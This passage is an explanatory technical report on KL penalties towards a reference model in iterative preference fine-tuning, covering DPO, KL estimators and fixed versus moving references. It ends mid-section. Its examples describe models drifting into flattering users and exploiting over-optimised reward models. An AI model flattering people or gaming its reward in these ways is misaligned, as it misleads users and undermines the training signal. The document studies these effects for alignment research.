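# KL regularisation towards a reference model in iterative preference fine-tuning

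## Preference fine-tuning in rounds and the role of a reference model

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of language model training. Developers take a model that can already follow instructions, collect judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and train the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. Many developers then repeat the process with fresh answers from the adjusted model and fresh judgements. The training objective usually includes a penalty for moving away from an earlier model, known as the reference model. The standard measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so the practice is called KL regularisation.

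The KL penalty was introduced to sequence-generating networks to preserve what they had learned from data and the variety of their output. Whether it does so in today's language models depends on what KL measures, how heavily the objective weights it and, when training runs over several rounds, which earlier model serves as the reference.

### Policies, preference pairs and reward models

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers y for any prompt x. In reinforcement learning, a model in training, viewed as this distribution, is called the policy, or π.

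A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better one. The label may come from a paid rater, a user or another model, and it is noisy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the researchers themselves agreed with one another on only about 73% of pairs when comparing summaries of Reddit posts.

The Bradley–Terry model turns such noisy comparisons into scores. It gives each answer a number r and sets the probability that a rater prefers the first answer to the second at

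1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)).

If two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time. If the first answer scores one point higher, it wins about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them.

A reward model is a network that learns these scores. To build theirs, Stiennon and colleagues took a copy of the language model, added an output layer that produces a single number, and trained it to minimise −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the labelled pairs, where σ is the logistic function in the formula above. This became the usual method. The loss is small when the preferred answer has the higher score. After training, the reward model can score answers that no rater has read, but its scores can be badly wrong, which is the main reason for adding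 a penalty.

### KL divergence and the standard objective

Suppose a user submits a mediocre poem, and only two answers are possible, a frank one and a flattering one. The reference model gives each a probability of 50%. After training, the policy gives the flattering answer 90% and the frank one 10%. The logarithm of policy probability over reference probability is ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59 for the flattering answer and ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ −1.61 for the frank one. KL is the average of these log-ratios, weighted by how often the policy itself gives each answer:

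0.9 × 0.59 + 0.1 × (−1.61) ≈ 0.37 nats.

The nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. KL is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, but unlike an everyday distance, it depends on the direction of comparison. Swapping the two models and averaging over the reference model's answers gives 0.51 nats. This is the forward KL, and the earlier quantity is the reverse KL. If the policy never gave the frank answer, the reverse KL would be only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the forward KL would be infinite. In this report, "KL" alone means the reverse KL.

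The standard objective combines reward and KL. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, gives it, training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

averaged over prompts, with the answers y drawn from the policy. The first term raises the probability of answers with high scores. The second subtracts β points of reward for every nat between the policy and the reference model π_ref. The penalty weight β therefore works like an exchange rate between reward and movement.

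To see the effect, suppose that raters enjoy praise, so that the reward model scores the flattering answer 1 and the frank answer 0.

| Policy (flattering / frank) | Expected reward | KL in nats | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 100% / 0% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

With the heavier weight, the middle policy is the best of the three. With the lighter one, total flattery wins. The unchanged policy wins in neither column, and no finite β would make it the best policy overall, since the first small step away from the reference costs almost nothing in KL and gains some reward. (The exact optimum has a closed form, which also underlies direct preference optimisation, or DPO, a method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model.)

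Fixing β does not limit how far the policy can move from the reference model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL, such as 10 nats, and adjusted β automatically, raising it when the KL was above the target and lowering it when the KL was below.

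There are too many possible answers to compute the KL exactly, so training code estimates it from sampled answers. For each token, the code subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's and multiplies the difference by β to get the penalty. The penalty applies to every token, whereas the reward is usually given once, at the end of the answer. The estimate for a single answer can be negative, which happens when the policy gives that answer a lower probability than the reference model does. Because the log-ratios are summed over tokens, totals tend to grow with length. One target was 10 nats for continuations of about 24 tokens, while totals in experiments with longer answers have reached the hundreds.

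### One round, and then several

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual training sequence: pretraining on next-token prediction over a large body of text, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then reward modelling and reinforcement learning. The starting model is the one that enters the first round of preference training, and it is usually the supervised fine-tuned model.

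The term "base model" can refer to either the pretrained model or the model from which preference fine-tuning starts. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) uses "base" for a pretrained Llama checkpoint, while *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) uses "base policy" for a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning. The difference matters because a penalty towards the fine-tuned model cannot preserve anything that supervised fine-tuning has already removed. If the pretrained model was more varied, staying close to the fine-tuned model will not restore that variety.

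One round of preference training with a reward model goes as follows.

1. Sample two or more answers to each prompt from some model.
2. Ask raters which answer is better.
3. Train a reward model on the labelled pairs.
4. Train the policy to maximise the standard objective.

DPO merges the last two steps. In either case the result is a new policy, and the developers can stop there.

The reason to run another round is a weakness in step 3. The reward model was trained on answers from the old policy. As training proceeds, the new policy's answers become less like those, and the reward model's scores eventually stop matching raters' preferences. Further training then raises the score while true quality falls, which is called over-optimisation. A second round replaces the old data with comparisons of the new policy's answers. The next reward model is trained on these comparisons, and the policy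 is then trained against it, which changes the policy's answers again.

### Three places for an earlier model

From the second round onwards, there is more than one earlier model to choose from, and a round can use an earlier model in three places.

A model can have three roles in a round of preference fine-tuning. It can generate the answers that raters compare, supply the initial weights for training, and serve as the reference. The reference is a frozen copy that only assigns probabilities to the policy's answers, and these probabilities are used to compute the log-ratio. In the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert writes that the reference is typically the instruction-tuned model from before reinforcement learning.

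In the first round, the same model commonly writes the answers, provides the initial weights and serves as the reference. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which uses two rounds of DPO to train a model that describes the internal features of language models, is a typical case. Its supervised model filled all three roles in round one, and the model trained in that round then wrote the answers and served as the reference in round two. According to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), iterative DPO typically makes the latest policy the next reference in this way. Researchers have also tried several other arrangements.

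| Experiment | Source of new answers | Initial weights | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues (2022) | Several recent policies at once | Starting model | Starting model |
| Wolf and colleagues, restart | Latest policy | Starting model | Starting model |
| Wolf and colleagues, interpolation | Latest policy | Blend of the last round's first and final weights | The same blend |
| Roe and colleagues, continued training | Preferred: latest policy. Rejected: initial model | Latest policy | Latest policy |
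| Roe and colleagues, restart | Preferred: latest policy. Rejected: initial model | Initial model | Initial model |

The last two columns match in every row, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the reference. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and then trained them over repeated cycles to prefer their own latest answers. The trait often grew when each cycle continued from the last checkpoint, and mostly did not when each cycle restarted from the initial model. Restarting both kept the reference fixed and discarded the weights in which the trait had accumulated, so the experiment does not show which of the two changes mattered. The same problem affects Wolf and colleagues' finding that restarting from the supervised model was the most robust choice against over-optimisation.

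In theory, the sampling distribution, the reference policy and the initial weights can be clearly separated. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, use one symbol for the distribution that supplies the answers and another for the reference policy, and derive the best policy as a function of both. The initial weights do not appear in their formula. The problem they study has a single solution, so an ideal optimiser would reach it from any starting point. Actual training stops after a limited number of steps and may never get near that solution, so the initial weights matter in practice.

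Software defaults can also change the reference model between rounds without the developer intending it. If the user doesn't specify a reference model, the training code for *Rewriting or Reweighting?* uses a frozen copy of the policy from the start of DPO. When a developer starts a second round from the first round's output and leaves that setting blank, that output becomes the new reference.

A fourth earlier model, a very recent version of the policy, has a different role. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm in most of the early work, limits how far each update moves from this version. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out that this limit controls the speed of change. It slows the growth of KL from the initial policy, but only indirectly, because many small updates can still add up to a large change.

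### Early history, 2016 to 2022

The KL penalty is older than chat assistants. The early work below used models far smaller or cruder than current ones, but most of the later questions already appear in it.

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained networks to compose melodies. A network trained only to predict the next note produced tunes that wandered, so they added a reward for obeying rules of music theory. Earlier researchers who combined training on data with reinforcement learning had mostly used the data-trained network only for initial weights, and reinforcement learning then overwrote what it had learned. Jaques and colleagues kept a second, frozen copy of the network and penalised the trained network's KL divergence from it, an idea they took from a branch of control theory. They noted that the penalty also includes a bonus for entropy, meaning spread-out probabilities,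 which suited a task where variety mattered. One of the control methods they built on had used a moving reference, the previous iteration's policy, instead of a fixed one.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and replaced hand-written rewards with a model of human preferences. Their reference was the language model before any preference training. They explained that the penalty acts as an entropy bonus and keeps the policy where the reward model is still valid. In their story-writing tasks, it also partly defined the task, since raters judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, a policy rewarded for cheerful prose produced strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

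A more telling case from the same project was a coding error that reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so that training pushed the policy towards the lowest ratings while still keeping it close to natural language. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the policy soon wrote only such text, in intelligible English, even when the prompt was innocent. One overnight bug is hardly an experiment, but in this case the penalty kept the text fluent without preventing it from becoming sexually explicit.

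Ziegler and colleagues at first collected labels continuously while the policy trained, but found that this made debugging difficult and hurt data quality. They proposed instead to collect a batch of labels, train, sample from the new policy and repeat, which is how modern rounds work. Stiennon and colleagues adopted this approach for summaries, though they acknowledge changing their procedures along the way. They also used the supervised model as the reference instead of the pretrained one. By varying β, they showed that light training against the reward model improved the summaries, but that over-optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preferences. OpenAI's own account of the work, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, includes an over-optimised summary that begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

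Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) then used regular rounds in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updating Anthropic's assistant roughly once a week for about five weeks. Raters talked to the newest policies, and the team added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and policies on the mixture. Each new policy started from the same initial model. The team worried that reinforcement learning lowers entropy and would make the collected answers too alike, so they deployed several versions to raters at the same time. In a controlled comparison with datasets of equal size, raters clearly preferred the policy whose data included the later rounds.

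The KL penalty contributed little to this success. Bai and colleagues set β at 0.001, and KL typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 points of reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 0.1-point advantage raises the probability that a response is preferred from 50% to about 52.5%. They wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

Bai and colleagues did find KL useful as a measure. Over much of training, reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of KL from the initial policy. They explained that for a small change in the policy, reward grows in proportion to the change, while KL grows with its square. The example of the two answers to the poet shows the same pattern. Moving the flattering answer from 50% to 60% raises expected reward by 0.1 and KL by 0.020 nats. Moving it from 50% to 70% doubles the gain in reward but raises KL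 by 0.082 nats, about four times as much. Bai and colleagues took the pattern as a sign that most of their training stayed in this small-change regime, and they speculated that reinforcement learning there might be concentrating the model on behaviours it already had rather than teaching it new ones.

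## How the penalty works within one round

For a fixed reward, reference model and β, the standard objective has exactly one best policy. The formula for this policy shows which properties of the reference model the penalty preserves and which can change. DPO can be derived from the same formula in a few lines.

### The best policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the formula as follows. For a single prompt x, the objective is the average, over the policy's answers, of

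r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of

log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β.

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms combine into one:

log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))].

The values in the denominator do not sum to one across all answers. Call their sum Z(x), and divide by it to get a proper probability distribution:

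π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. So the best policy is π*, which is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

In the poem example, the reference is 50/50 and the rewards are 1 and 0. At β = 1, the best policy gives the flattering answer with 73% probability and achieves an objective of 0.62, higher than any of the three policies compared earlier. At β = 0.1, the probability of the flattering answer rises to 99.995%.

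Under this formula, raising an answer's reward by β multiplies its odds against any other answer by e, or about 2.7. Two answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the reference model, however small β is. An answer that the reference model never gives still has zero probability, no matter how high its reward is.

### The reference model as a prior

Bayes' rule has the same shape: multiply a prior probability by the strength of the evidence, then rescale. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula this way, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the best policy as the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo*, a 2026 paper on black-box agents, *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), includes a proof of the same equivalence. (With a moving reference, one round's posterior becomes the next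 round's prior.)

Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, so they treat the collapse as a flaw in the objective, not the reward model. In their view, the prior explains how penalised training can keep the original model's fluency and diversity.

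How much the policy keeps of the reference model's behaviour depends on β, though. Halving β has the same effect as counting the evidence twice, and enough evidence overwhelms any nonzero prior. If the reference model gave the flattering answer a probability of only 1%, the best policy at β = 0.1 would still give it 99.6%. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers limited guidance on choosing settings such as β.

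They also distinguish two ways for training to fail. Developers can define the wrong target distribution, or define the right one and not reach it. Two papers from 2026 concern the second kind.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a reward of 1 for valid answers and 0 for the rest. As β shrinks, π* approaches the reference model restricted to valid answers, keeping all their variety. But a real network may be unable to represent that distribution, and training can then reach only the best policy that the network can represent. At β = 0.001, one extra percentage point of valid answers outweighs almost 10 nats of extra KL, so a narrow policy that is valid slightly more often can beat a varied one. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

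In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), a weak KL penalty can let the policy drift a long way in the wrong direction, even when every answer has its own parameter and the gradients are exact. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to come close to the maximum reward, but its pull towards the reference then becomes strong only after the probability of the best answers has shrunk exponentially.

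### From the formula to DPO

Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Replacing π* with the model in training gives the DPO loss for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

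−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

The reference model supplies two fixed log-probabilities per pair, one for each answer. If training starts from the reference model, both log-ratios between the trained model and the reference are zero, and the loss is ln 2. The loss falls as the preferred answer's log-ratio rises relative to the rejected one's.

Here β sets how far apart the two answers' log-ratios must be to represent a given preference, rather than the penalty per nat. For an answer that raters prefer 90% of the time, the gap has to reach ln 9/β, which is 22 nats at β = 0.1 and 220 nats at β = 0.01. If the data contain only one label for each pair, as is common, the loss on that pair keeps falling however large the gap grows.

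The derivation also assumes that the answers in the data came from the reference model. For public datasets whose original model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred answers and use that model as the reference.

### What DPO leaves uncontrolled

The loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so both can fall together. Cutting the preferred answer's probability tenfold and the rejected answer's a hundredfold gives the same loss as raising the preferred answer's tenfold and leaving the rejected answer's unchanged. In the first case, the removed probability has to go to other answers, and the loss for that pair does not determine which ones.

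Suppose the model could also give the poet a third answer, a string of gibberish that has probability 10⁻²⁰ under the reference model. A policy that assigns 40% to the flattering answer, 40% to the frank one and 20% to the gibberish has the same DPO loss on the flattering–frank pair as the untrained model, but its KL divergence from the reference model is 8.7 nats.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version with three answers, one of which the reference model never gives. A policy can fit the rewards of the other two almost perfectly and still have infinite KL. Language models normally give every token some probability, so in practice the KL would be finite but possibly huge. The proof shows that such a policy can have a small DPO error, but it doesn't show that training will find one.

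Online reinforcement learning computes the penalty on fresh answers from the policy, so it penalises gibberish as soon as the policy produces it. Song and colleagues show that if the learned rewards lie between −R and R, the KL of the best policy is at most 2R/β. This bound is often loose. For rewards between −1 and 1, it is 20 nats at β = 0.1 and 2,000 nats at β = 0.001, the value Bai and colleagues used.

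Song and colleagues then added an online KL penalty to DPO. Their method, HyPO, samples fresh answers but doesn't need labels for them. On Reddit summaries, it lowered the KL from 45 to 27 nats for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 69 to 49 nats for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Their win rates, with GPT-4 as judge, rose from 42% to 46% and from 44% to 50.5%, respectively. DPO's built-in penalty had therefore left much avoidable movement away from the reference model. Iterative DPO also trains on fresh answers, but it controls the log-ratios only on the answers it samples and labels.

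### Reverse and forward KL on two peaks

Suppose the reference model now gives the frank answer 49.5% of the time, the flattering answer 49.5% of the time and a muddled mixture of the two 1% of the time, so its distribution has two peaks with a valley between them. The table compares two policies that depart from this distribution in different ways.

| Policy (frank / muddled / flattering) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
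|---|---|---|
| Narrow: 1% / 1% / 98% | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| Blurred: 30% / 40% / 30% | 1.18 | 0.46 |

Reverse KL is lower for the policy that drops a peak, and forward KL is lower for the policy that puts probability in the valley between peaks. Textbooks therefore call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mode-covering. In the two-answer example, a policy that gives only the flattering answer has an infinite forward KL, but its reverse KL is only 0.70 nats, a fixed penalty that a modest reward can outweigh. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on image-generating diffusion models, describes such a collapse under reverse KL as "without penalty", which is too strong because the reverse KL is still above zero.

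Once a reward enters, β matters at least as much as the direction. With forward KL as the penalty, the best policy is

π(y|x) = β π_ref(y|x) / (λ − r(x, y)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. If the flattering answer earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the frank answer keeps the following share under each penalty.

| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
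| 1 | 26.7% | 29.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.0045% | 4.7% |
| 0.01 | about 10⁻⁴² % | 0.49% |

At β = 1 the two penalties hardly differ. As β shrinks, the frank answer's share of the probability falls exponentially under reverse KL but only in proportion to β under forward KL. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves more generally that, under forward KL, almost all the probability ends up on the best strategy if the gap between the best reward and the next is large enough relative to β.

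Experiments have not settled which direction is better. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better when a small model learned mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the model's answers more random than the task required. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared both directions with other penalties over a range of weights. Each of these penalties either reduced the share of correct answers or moved the policy further from the reference model's mix of correct answers than the paper's new penalty, which targets that mix directly.

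### Estimating KL from samples

To estimate KL from the policy's sampled answers, most training code uses one of three formulas from a blog post by Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*. Let u be the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's. Then

- k1 = −log u, the plain log-ratio
- k2 = ½(log u)²
- k3 = u − 1 − log u.

For the earlier policy that gave the flattering answer 90% against a reference of 50%, and treating each answer as one token, the values are:

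| Estimator | Flattering answer | Frank answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

The true KL is 0.37 nats. k1 and k3 are correct on average, but k2 is biased. k3 is never negative, and it varies far less than k1 when the two models are close. If the policy gave the flattering answer 55% of the time instead of 90%, k3's standard deviation would be about 1/150 of k1's, but at 90% k3 no longer has this advantage. k3 is also correct on average only for tokens sampled from the policy, according to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes another estimator to reduce k1's variance.

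### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

Training uses the gradient of the KL with respect to the weights, and a good estimate of the KL does not guarantee a good estimate of that gradient. Changing the weights changes both how often the policy gives each answer and the log-ratio of each answer. Code that puts the penalty in the reward treats the estimate as a fixed number, so it captures only the change in frequencies. Code that puts the penalty in the loss differentiates the estimate with the samples held fixed, so it captures only the change in the log-ratios.

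*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) derives the gradient that each estimator gives. With k1, the part of the gradient that comes from the log-ratios averages to zero because probabilities sum to one, so k1 gives the correct gradient in the reward but only adds noise in the loss. k2 is a biased estimate of the KL, but in the loss it gives the correct gradient when applied to the log-ratio of the whole answer. k3 in the loss gives the gradient of forward KL (which Tang and Munos call "reverse").

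GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm for reasoning models, usually uses that last combination. Tang and Munos confirmed in a small experiment with exact probabilities that this combination converges to the best policy for forward KL. In the two-peaked example at β = 0.1, it would give the frank answer a probability of 4.7%, whereas the best policy under the stated objective would give it 0.0045%.

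k3 in the reward is worse. In the table above, it charges the frank answer 2.39 and the flattering one 0.14. Reinforcement learning makes heavily charged answers rarer, so the penalty drives the policy further from the reference model. k1 gives the frank answer a bonus of 1.61 and pulls the policy back.

In an answer of many tokens, each token affects which tokens can follow, and a loss that handles tokens one at a time leaves out this effect. With k2, such a loss gives only part of the correct gradient. With k3, it gives the gradient of a forward KL for each next token, measured along text that the policy wrote, which is not the gradient of any KL between whole answers.

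*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested four of these combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with the initial model as the reference throughout.

| Penalty | Average gradient | Training in Shah and colleagues' main runs |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | Reverse KL, correct | Stable |
| k1 in loss | Zero, plus noise | Unstable at several values of β |
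| k3 in reward | Incorrect | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable |

Of the two stable choices, k1 in the reward gave higher scores. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the relative gain was about 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, which were outside the training domain. For Llama, the gain was larger on mathematics than on science. Putting the same estimator in both the reward and the loss also gives a correct gradient, even for k3. In Shah and colleagues' test, this combination also scored higher than k3 in the loss alone.

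These results apply when the policy trains on its own latest answers. When it trains on answers from an older version, none of the four combinations gives a correct gradient, although k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss still stabilised runs that failed without a penalty.

Putting k1 in the reward gave better scores than putting k3 in the loss, but it also gave lower entropy, meaning less varied output. Shah and colleagues could not explain the difference in scores by either entropy or the forward KL. A larger β lowered scores in both stable setups, and in a test on code reasoning, training without any penalty did best. A program could check the answers to all of these tasks, so one of the main reasons for a penalty, to stop the policy from exploiting a learned reward model, did not apply.

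Two teams can report the same β and the same reference model and still apply different penalties. The difference may result from a library setting, and comparisons between papers need to account for it.

### Strength and choice of the reference in DPO

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) is the main early study of the reference model in single-round DPO, but it is now mostly of historical interest. Liu, Liu and Cohan trained two models with about 7 billion parameters and scored them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. The scores below are corrected for length.

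| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | Degenerate output |

Both models did best with a β well below the 0.1 common at the time, and both got worse when β fell slightly further. One benefit of a small β is that it reduces the influence of the reference model's odds, which remain a factor in the closed-form optimum. Before DPO, Mistral gave the preferred answer the higher probability in only 43.5% of validation pairs. At β = 0.1, the log-ratios ranked 72% of pairs correctly, but the policy's probabilities ranked fewer than half correctly. At β = 0.01, the policy's probabilities ranked 60.5% correctly.

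The drawback of a small β was its effect on individual tokens. The log-probabilities of a few tokens fell by 10 nats or more on average, which is a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Among frequent tokens, the one that ends an answer had the largest drop, and answers grew longer. A penalty on whole answers does not prevent changes this extreme in individual tokens. Removing the reference model made the length problem worse. The best run without one scored 12.8, and its answers were about twice as long as those from the best DPO run.

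Liu and colleagues also tried stronger models as the reference. Mistral's best score rose from 16.3 to 20.3 with a later instruction-tuned Mistral model as the reference, but fell to 15.4 with Llama-3-70B. Tulu, which descends from Llama 2, improved slightly with the Llama reference and got worse with the Mistral one. Liu and colleagues concluded that a stronger reference helps only if it resembles the model being trained.

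The Mistral result may come more from imitating the stronger reference than from regularisation. That reference alone scored 20.6, the trained model never surpassed it, and the best β was 1, a hundred times the best value with the original reference. A penalty of this kind pulls the policy towards a model other than the one it started from, so it can't be relied on to preserve the starting model's traits.

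*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact best policy when the objective contains a weighted sum of reverse KLs, one for each of several references. In the formula for π*, a weighted geometric mean of the references replaces the single reference. To compute it, each reference's probability for an answer is raised to the power of that reference's weight, and the results are multiplied together and rescaled. If one reference gives an answer almost no probability, the mean is close to zero too, so adding a reference can narrow the range of answers as well as widen it.

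## How the choice of reference adds up over rounds

From the second round on, developers can keep the starting model as the reference (a fixed reference), update the reference each round to the policy that the last round produced (a moving reference), or blend the two (a mixed reference). To compute a mixed reference, they raise the latest policy's probability for each answer to the power α, multiply it by the starting model's probability to the power 1 − α, and rescale the results to sum to one. The exponent α is the mixing share. The reference is fixed at α = 0 and moving at α = 1.

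In the first round, all three choices of reference are the same, because the latest policy is still the starting model. In later rounds, they allow very different amounts of total movement at the same β.

### A simplified derivation

The following derivation assumes that the reward r and the penalty weight β stay fixed and that each round of training reaches its exact optimal policy. Real training meets none of these conditions, so this simplified derivation does not forecast its results.

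Write π₀ for the starting model and π_t for the policy after round t. By the closed form for a single round, training multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales. In logarithms, leaving out constants that are the same for every answer to a prompt, this is

log π_t = log π_ref + r/β.

Let s_t be the log-ratio of the policy to the starting model, log(π_t/π₀), after round t.

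- With a fixed reference, s_t = r/β in every round. Round five ends exactly where round one did.
- With a moving reference, each round adds r/β to the last round's log-ratio, so s_T = T · r/β after T rounds.
- With a mixed reference, the reference's own log-ratio to the starting model is α · s_{t−1}, so s_t = α · s_{t−1} + r/β. Starting from zero, this adds up to (1 + α + α² + … + α^(T−1)) · r/β, which equals (1 − α^T)/(1 − α) · r/β.

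As the number of rounds T grows, α^T shrinks to zero and the mixed sum approaches 1/(1 − α) times r/β. Training with a mixed reference therefore converges to the same policy as training with a fixed reference and a penalty weight of β(1 − α). With a moving reference, the policy after T rounds matches the one a fixed reference gives with a weight of β/T, and it keeps changing until all the probability is on the highest-scoring answers.

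If a flattering answer starts with a probability of 10%, its odds against the frank alternative are 1 to 9. When its reward is one point higher and β is 1, its log-odds rise by 1, which multiplies the odds by e.

| After round | Fixed | Moving | Mixed, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 23% | 45% | 33% |
| 3 | 23% | 69% | 39% |
| 4 | 23% | 86% | 42% |
| 5 | 23% | 94% | 44% |
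| Limit | 23% | 100% | 45% |

When β is small relative to the reward, flattery becomes dominant in a single round, whether or not the reference is updated later. The choice of reference therefore matters most for small biases. Suppose raters prefer flattery only 51% of the time, an advantage of about 0.04 points that people would probably not notice in one round's labels. At β = 0.1, the probability of the flattering answer stays at 14% with a fixed reference, but rises to 45% after five rounds and 86% after ten with a moving one.

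### Small steps, large totals

In the moving column of the table, the KL between each policy and its own reference never exceeds 0.12 nats, and the five values add up to 0.42. But the KL between the final policy and the starting model is 1.96 nats, out of a possible 2.30. It is 0.07 nats with the fixed reference and 0.38 with the mixed one. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so T equal steps in the same direction produce roughly T² times the KL of one step.

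A team that logs only the KL from the current reference could easily miss how much the model has changed over several rounds. In the example, that KL falls from 0.12 nats in round three to 0.04 in round five, while the probability of the flattering answer rises from 69% to 94%.

If rewards lie between −R and R, Song and colleagues' bound of 2R/β nats applies in every round when the reference is fixed. With a moving reference, the bound after T rounds is 2RT/β. With a mixed reference, it never exceeds 2R/(β(1 − α)). These bounds hold even if the reward changes from round to round.

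When the reward changes between rounds, the choice of reference also determines how much earlier rewards count. With a fixed reference, the best policy depends only on the latest reward. With a moving reference, it depends on the sum of all rewards so far. With a mixed reference, it depends on a weighted sum in which a reward from k rounds ago counts α^k as much as the latest. Suppose the first reward model scores a flattering answer one point higher and all later ones are neutral. With a fixed reference, the probability of the flattering answer returns to 10% in round two. With a moving reference, it stays at 23% until a later reward model penalises flattery. With a mixed reference and α = 0.5, it falls to 15% in round two and is almost back to 10% by round five.

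This memory can also be useful. If each round's reward model makes independent errors, the true signal grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the errors grow only with the square root of that number. A moving reference therefore averages out noise, whereas with a fixed reference each round's model is exposed to the full noise of its reward model. But errors that raters share in every round, such as a taste for praise, grow as fast as the signal. Developers can get some of the same averaging with a fixed reference by training each reward model on all the comparisons so far, as Bai and colleagues did.

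The least realistic assumption is probably that each round reaches its best policy. If training stops early and the next round starts from the resulting weights, a policy with a fixed reference can also move a little further each round until it reaches the optimum. A trait that grows from round to round therefore does not prove that a moving reference caused the growth. A test that uses the same β for both kinds of reference also compares two effective penalty strengths, which complicates most of the experiments that follow.

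### α-SPIN: a mixed reference in self-play

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) needs no preference labels. In each round, the previous policy answers prompts from a supervised dataset, and DPO trains the model to prefer the dataset's answers to the policy's own. The previous policy is also the reference, so the reference changes each round. SPIN's performance can be unstable. In *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce this instability with an additional penalty for distance from the starting model. They called this method α-SPIN.

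Their objective replaces the usual KL term with

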